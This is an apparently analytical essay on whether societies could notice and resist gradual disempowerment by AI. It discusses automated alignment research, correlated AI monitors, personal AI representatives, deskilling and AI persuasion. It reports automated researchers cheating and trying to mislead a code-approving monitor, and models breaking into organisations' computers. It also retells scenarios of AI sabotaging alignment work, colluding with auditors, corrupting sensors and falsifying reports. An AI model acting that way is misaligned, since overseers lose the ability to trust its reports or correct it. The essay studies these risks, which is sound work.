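Davidson and his critics discussed the British monarchy because they disagreed about whether formal authority can become empty without anyone noticing. Kulveit gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the thirteenth century, its predecessors collected customs for the king, who had a lot of say in what they charged and could spend the proceeds. It still collects money in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in what it charges or how the money is spent.

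One participant objected that kings lost their power through war and execution, so the parallel would be AI systems violently overthrowing a few governments, after which the others surrendered peacefully. That is closer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment. Someone else doubted that medieval kings had ever been as powerful as they claimed, since they depended on landowners and nobles who could remove them.

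Both sides are right, but about different centuries. The Stuart kings fought to keep their power and lost. After the revolution of 1688, monarchs could still veto laws and choose ministers, but they lost most of that power quietly. Queen Anne vetoed a bill in 1708, and no monarch has done so since, although Parliament never abolished the veto. In 1834 William IV replaced the government with one he preferred, but it could not command a majority in the House of Commons, and he had to take the old ministers back within months. In 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that a republic had "insinuated itself beneath the folds of a Monarchy". He thought that many ordinary people still believed the Queen governed them.

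Formal authority can lose its real power while much of the public fails to notice. It helped that earlier kings had been defeated by force, because their successors knew what might happen if they insisted on using their authority. The politicians who gained the power also knew that they had it. In a slow AI failure, there might be no group that knew it held power, if ministers believed they were still deciding and the AI systems had no view on who was.

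The veto became unusable because it went unused, and the same could happen to a minister's right to overrule an AI system. If she accepts every recommendation for 20 years, she keeps the right to refuse but loses the staff who could tell her what to do instead. Governments could guard against this by using the right regularly, for instance by running each benefits office without AI for one week a year. An office that got through the week could probably still stop using AI, and one that didn't would at least find out while some of its experienced staff were still there to help.

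## Whether AI can be trusted to help with the adaptation

Running a benefits office without AI for a week would show whether people could still manage alone. But many who expect societies to adapt to a slow failure think people wouldn't have to manage alone, because AI would help. The argument from slowness then depends on its last premise, that people can trust the AI that helps them adapt.

### How AI could speed up the response

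The government that needs six years to deal with automated benefits decisions spends two of them establishing that claimants have no one to appeal to. An AI system could read every complaint in the country and find this pattern within a month. It could also generate practice cases for the human reviewers, which might cut the time for training and testing them from two years to one. If parliament still took two years to pass the law, the whole response would take just over three years. A harm that doubled every year would grow about eightfold in that time, instead of 64-fold over six years.

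AI could also check other AI systems for faults before their release and monitor them afterwards, much as mail providers already use machine learning to filter spam. It could give claimants advice they can't afford now and help rival governments find terms both would accept. These tools improve as AI does, so the capacity to respond could grow along with the problem. Older slow harms, such as coal smoke, gave people no such help in reducing them.

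### Davidson's two outcomes

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that help from AI could make a slow failure unstable. As he understands it, gradual disempowerment needs AI that stays somewhat misaligned for years without seeking power. During those years, people would have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person.

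Davidson expects that if the systems are aligned enough to make some progress, they will produce better-aligned successors, which will make more progress. If they are too misaligned for that, he expects the work to stall. The AI might be secretly sabotaging it, which would be the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Or the AI might care only about earning its reward and have no interest in solving the problem. In that case, Davidson thinks people would probably notice, because an AI that already has its reward has no reason to hide what it did.

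Some invented numbers illustrate why a middle level of flaws might not last. If each generation of AI leaves its successor with 80% as many flaws as it had, 100 flaws fall to about 11 after ten generations. If each generation leaves 120% as many, they rise to about 620. The number stays near 100 only if each generation leaves close to 100% as many flaws as it had.

But this assumes that AI can find every kind of flaw equally well. Suppose 30 of the 100 flaws never show up in any test. AI researchers might remove the other 70 and stop there, with every test passed. Moderate misalignment would then be stable, and little more than that is required for Christiano's first scenario. Davidson acknowledges that moderate misalignment might persist, and that people might solve the technical problem but choose not to make AI truthful or loyal to human interests.

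### What automated researchers have done so far

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models that help to build their successors could also speed up alignment research. A larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, followed in August 2026. It covered ten known faults, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

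Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small AI model for about half an hour. It then saw the model's scores and tried again, and the five copies shared their results. They never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy answers from a more capable model. A separate AI monitor read their code before it ran.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed. A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half of its gap. There were three to five tests for each fault, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of

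(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, or 40%

A method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall, so the copies could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

The copies improved the models on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the copies had not been told about. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. This is good evidence that the copies did more than learn to pass particular tests.

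The comparison with people is less informative. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the AI got about 150 attempts and the researchers got one, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. In Anthropic's summary, AI closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%. The 20% is an average over six people's ideas, though, and the best AI method was only 20% ahead of the best human one, according to the same summary.

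Davidson's good outcome needs AI that can align a more capable successor, and one part of the study tried this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

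The copies also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases they tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked for cheating, so the check could have missed any trick that Opus 4.8 does not recognise as cheating.

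Chen and colleagues say that their results cover only faults people already know how to measure, and that the tests are proxies for how a model behaves in use. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also worry that some faults will appear only when AI works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get. This would add a third outcome to Davidson's list, and it looks at least as likely as the other two.

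### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that success on measurable faults will carry over to the rest of alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. One fuzzy task is deciding what a hundred experiments imply about the safety of a new system, and people's judgement about it may be consistently wrong.

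AI that learns from human approval gets better at whatever reviewers can judge, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an automated researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Even without any sabotage, an honest AI could therefore produce a convincing report that a dangerous system was safe.

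Sciences often recover from bad judgement because experiments eventually expose it, as they did with nineteenth-century physicists' belief that an aether carried light. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the error could be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument is weaker for a slow failure, because people would survive the early mistakes and could learn from them, but only if they found out about them.

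Using several AI monitors may help less than it seems to. Suppose AI systems take 1,000 harmful actions and a monitor misses 5% of them, which is 50. A second monitor that also misses 5% would miss only two or three of those 50, but this assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently.

Suppose instead that the second monitor comes from the same developer and was trained on much of the same data, so it misses 60% of what the first one missed. Then 30 harmful actions get through, about 12 times as many as with an independent monitor. An agency that tested each monitor separately would not see the difference, because the second could still miss 5% overall, the same 30 plus 20 that the first one caught. Even if each monitor added after the first caught 40% of the remaining harmful actions, it would take six of them to match one independent monitor. In practice it would probably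 take more, since the actions that get past the first few are the hardest for this kind of monitor to detect.

Christiano also worries about AI that seeks influence. In *What failure looks like*, he calls attempts to suppress such AI "immune systems". An influence-seeker that can outthink an immune system can hide from it, and might take it over and use it. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the immune systems will have to be automated. The training that produced influence-seeking AI could then produce immune systems that seek influence too.

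For now, developers can look for misbehaviour in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Anthropic says Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in that reasoning, but that this may not be true of future models. Other checks have already failed. After its models broke into three organisations' computers, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says it is still difficult to find a model's most worrying behaviour before release.

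### Christiano's story of a well-monitored world

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes what could happen if a competent society relied on automated checks. In the story, AI runs factories, investments and weapons programmes that people can no longer follow in detail, so they judge the systems by results. Early on, some of the results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure that every message from the city says all is well.

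People fix these problems by penalising AI for gains that later prove fraudulent, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that nobody could tamper with them all unnoticed. When criminals begin to use drones for theft and kidnapping, new rules make every attack traceable to someone. Hardly anyone understands how the rules work, but the attacks stop. People grow healthier, richer and happier by every measure they have.

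For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Some AI auditors always report that there is no problem, and more sceptical ones always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. Eventually the whole detection system fails at once. Machines disable or corrupt the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports continue to show that everything is perfect.

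The AI in this story tries to prevent bad reports and never seeks power for its own sake. At first, the easiest way to prevent bad reports is to prevent bad events. Each new layer of checks makes this more true, so the checks protect people for years, but they also leave hidden failures as the only kind possible. The ending does not surprise experts in the story, because they could improve the sensors only by thinking of new dangers themselves, and their thinking had become far too slow to keep up with the machines.

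Christiano made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so his story is not a forecast. He guessed that it was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each. The story also leaves out the work AI would do on alignment, which is the source of Davidson's hope. Christiano accepts part of the argument from slowness. He centres the story on about three years of rapid change and says a much slower version would be "significantly less scary", mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. His story is therefore best read as a warning about societies that add checks faster than they learn to understand them.

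### An AI representative for every person

The debate so far has been about whether the AI would be loyal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that if everyone had a loyal personal AI that gave good advice and acted on their behalf, this would resolve most of the concern about gradual disempowerment. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he expects these AIs to invest people's money as well as anyone else's AI could, and to warn shareholders who were losing control of a company or voters who were losing control of a government.

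His proposal requires representatives that are truly loyal, about as capable as the AI they compete with, and available before people lose their power. To make this more likely, he would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the most loyal version. He isn't sure that good representatives would arrive in time. He spent only about an hour and a half on the proposal, because he considers misaligned AI a greater danger.

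In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit replied that companies and governments would have AI too, and could pay for better models. Today a person who sues a large company faces other people and can sometimes outwit them. If both sides relied on AI, the person's cheap model would face the company's expensive one. A company's AI systems could also share information and work towards one goal, whereas millions of personal representatives would each work towards a different one. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help at the margin, and he and his co-authors had earlier recommended something similar.

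The lorry drivers illustrate the second problem. Suppose 100,000 of them have lost their jobs, and a new law would give each £100. A £1 million campaign would certainly get the law passed. The drivers' representatives could draw up a contract that commits each signatory to pay £20, but only once 50,000 have signed. Organising this by hand would be very laborious, but AI could do it in an afternoon, which supports Greenblatt's argument.

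But a driver gets his £100 whether or not he signs. If his representative expects 50,000 others to sign, it will loyally advise him to stay out and save the £20. If too many representatives give this advice, the campaign fails and every driver loses. The contract could require all 100,000 signatures, so that nobody gains by staying out, but then a single refusal would block it. Unions and governments deal with this problem by making everyone contribute. Kulveit similarly thinks people would need something like a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful.

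One reply to Greenblatt's proposal was that until AI is good enough to make up for its user's lack of skill, big companies and ministries will use it better than ordinary people do. By the time it is that good, it may already have replaced those people at work, leaving their representatives with little to bargain with. Another reply was that the powerful compete with one another, so some of them may want ordinary people as allies.

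Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Voters with loyal AI advisers would be more likely to notice that they need better institutions, and better institutions would make the advisers more useful. Nobody knows how bargaining between AI systems of very different strength turns out. Kulveit's research group began to test this but had to cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

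### Dependence and persuasion

Even an AI that works well can weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to check it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

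If AI caused the fall, it reduced skilled people's detection rate by about a fifth within months. The study can't establish that AI was the cause, because doctors and patients weren't randomly assigned and the centres were also doing many more examinations by then. But the result is worrying for any plan that relies on experts to take over when the AI fails.

AI can also influence the people who check it by persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

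The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it by a further 4.6 points. Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give money to charity.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. If an AI system has to convince an official before it can act, a government could limit how much and how fast it writes, which might remove most of its advantage over a skilled human advocate.

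These were text conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes, so they provide little evidence about an adviser that someone has trusted for years. Persuasive AI could also help people who want to warn the public about a decline. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that misaligned AI could use the same ability on the people who audit it.

### Help that people can check

Whether to trust AI depends on the task. If it reports a security hole, an engineer can check by trying to break in through it, but there is no such test for a claim that no holes exist. Similarly, if AI lists claimants whom a benefits system refused by mistake, an official can read those files without trusting the AI, but she can't tell from the list which other files it should have included.

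| Use of AI | How people can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in software | Reproduce each fault | Faults the AI did not report |
| Proving that a program meets its specification | Run the proof through a simple, separate checking program | Mistakes in the specification |
| Finding wrong decisions in public records | Read the files it picks out, and a random sample of the rest | Rare errors |
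| Watching other AI systems | Plant harmful actions and count how many it catches | Kinds of harm nobody thought to plant |
| Advising on where a policy will lead | Compare its short-term forecasts with events | Errors about the distant future |

Even a small random sample can show whether errors are common. If one benefits decision in 100 were wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen files would contain no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An official who checks 300 files and finds no errors can be fairly confident that fewer than one decision in 100 is wrong. But if the system did serious harm in one case in 10,000, the same sample would miss it 97% of the time.

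The uses near the top of the table are valuable, and a society could adopt them without settling the arguments about alignment. They would help most with detecting harm, which took decades for lead. They would help much less with deciding whether people were still steering their society, because there is no test for this and most of the evidence would come from AI.

Most of these checks also need people who can read a file, judge a forecast or recognise a fault without AI. The Polish doctors may have begun to lose that kind of skill within three months. A government that relied on AI for its response would have to pay some people to keep practising without it, which would be hardest to justify in years when the AI never seemed to be wrong.
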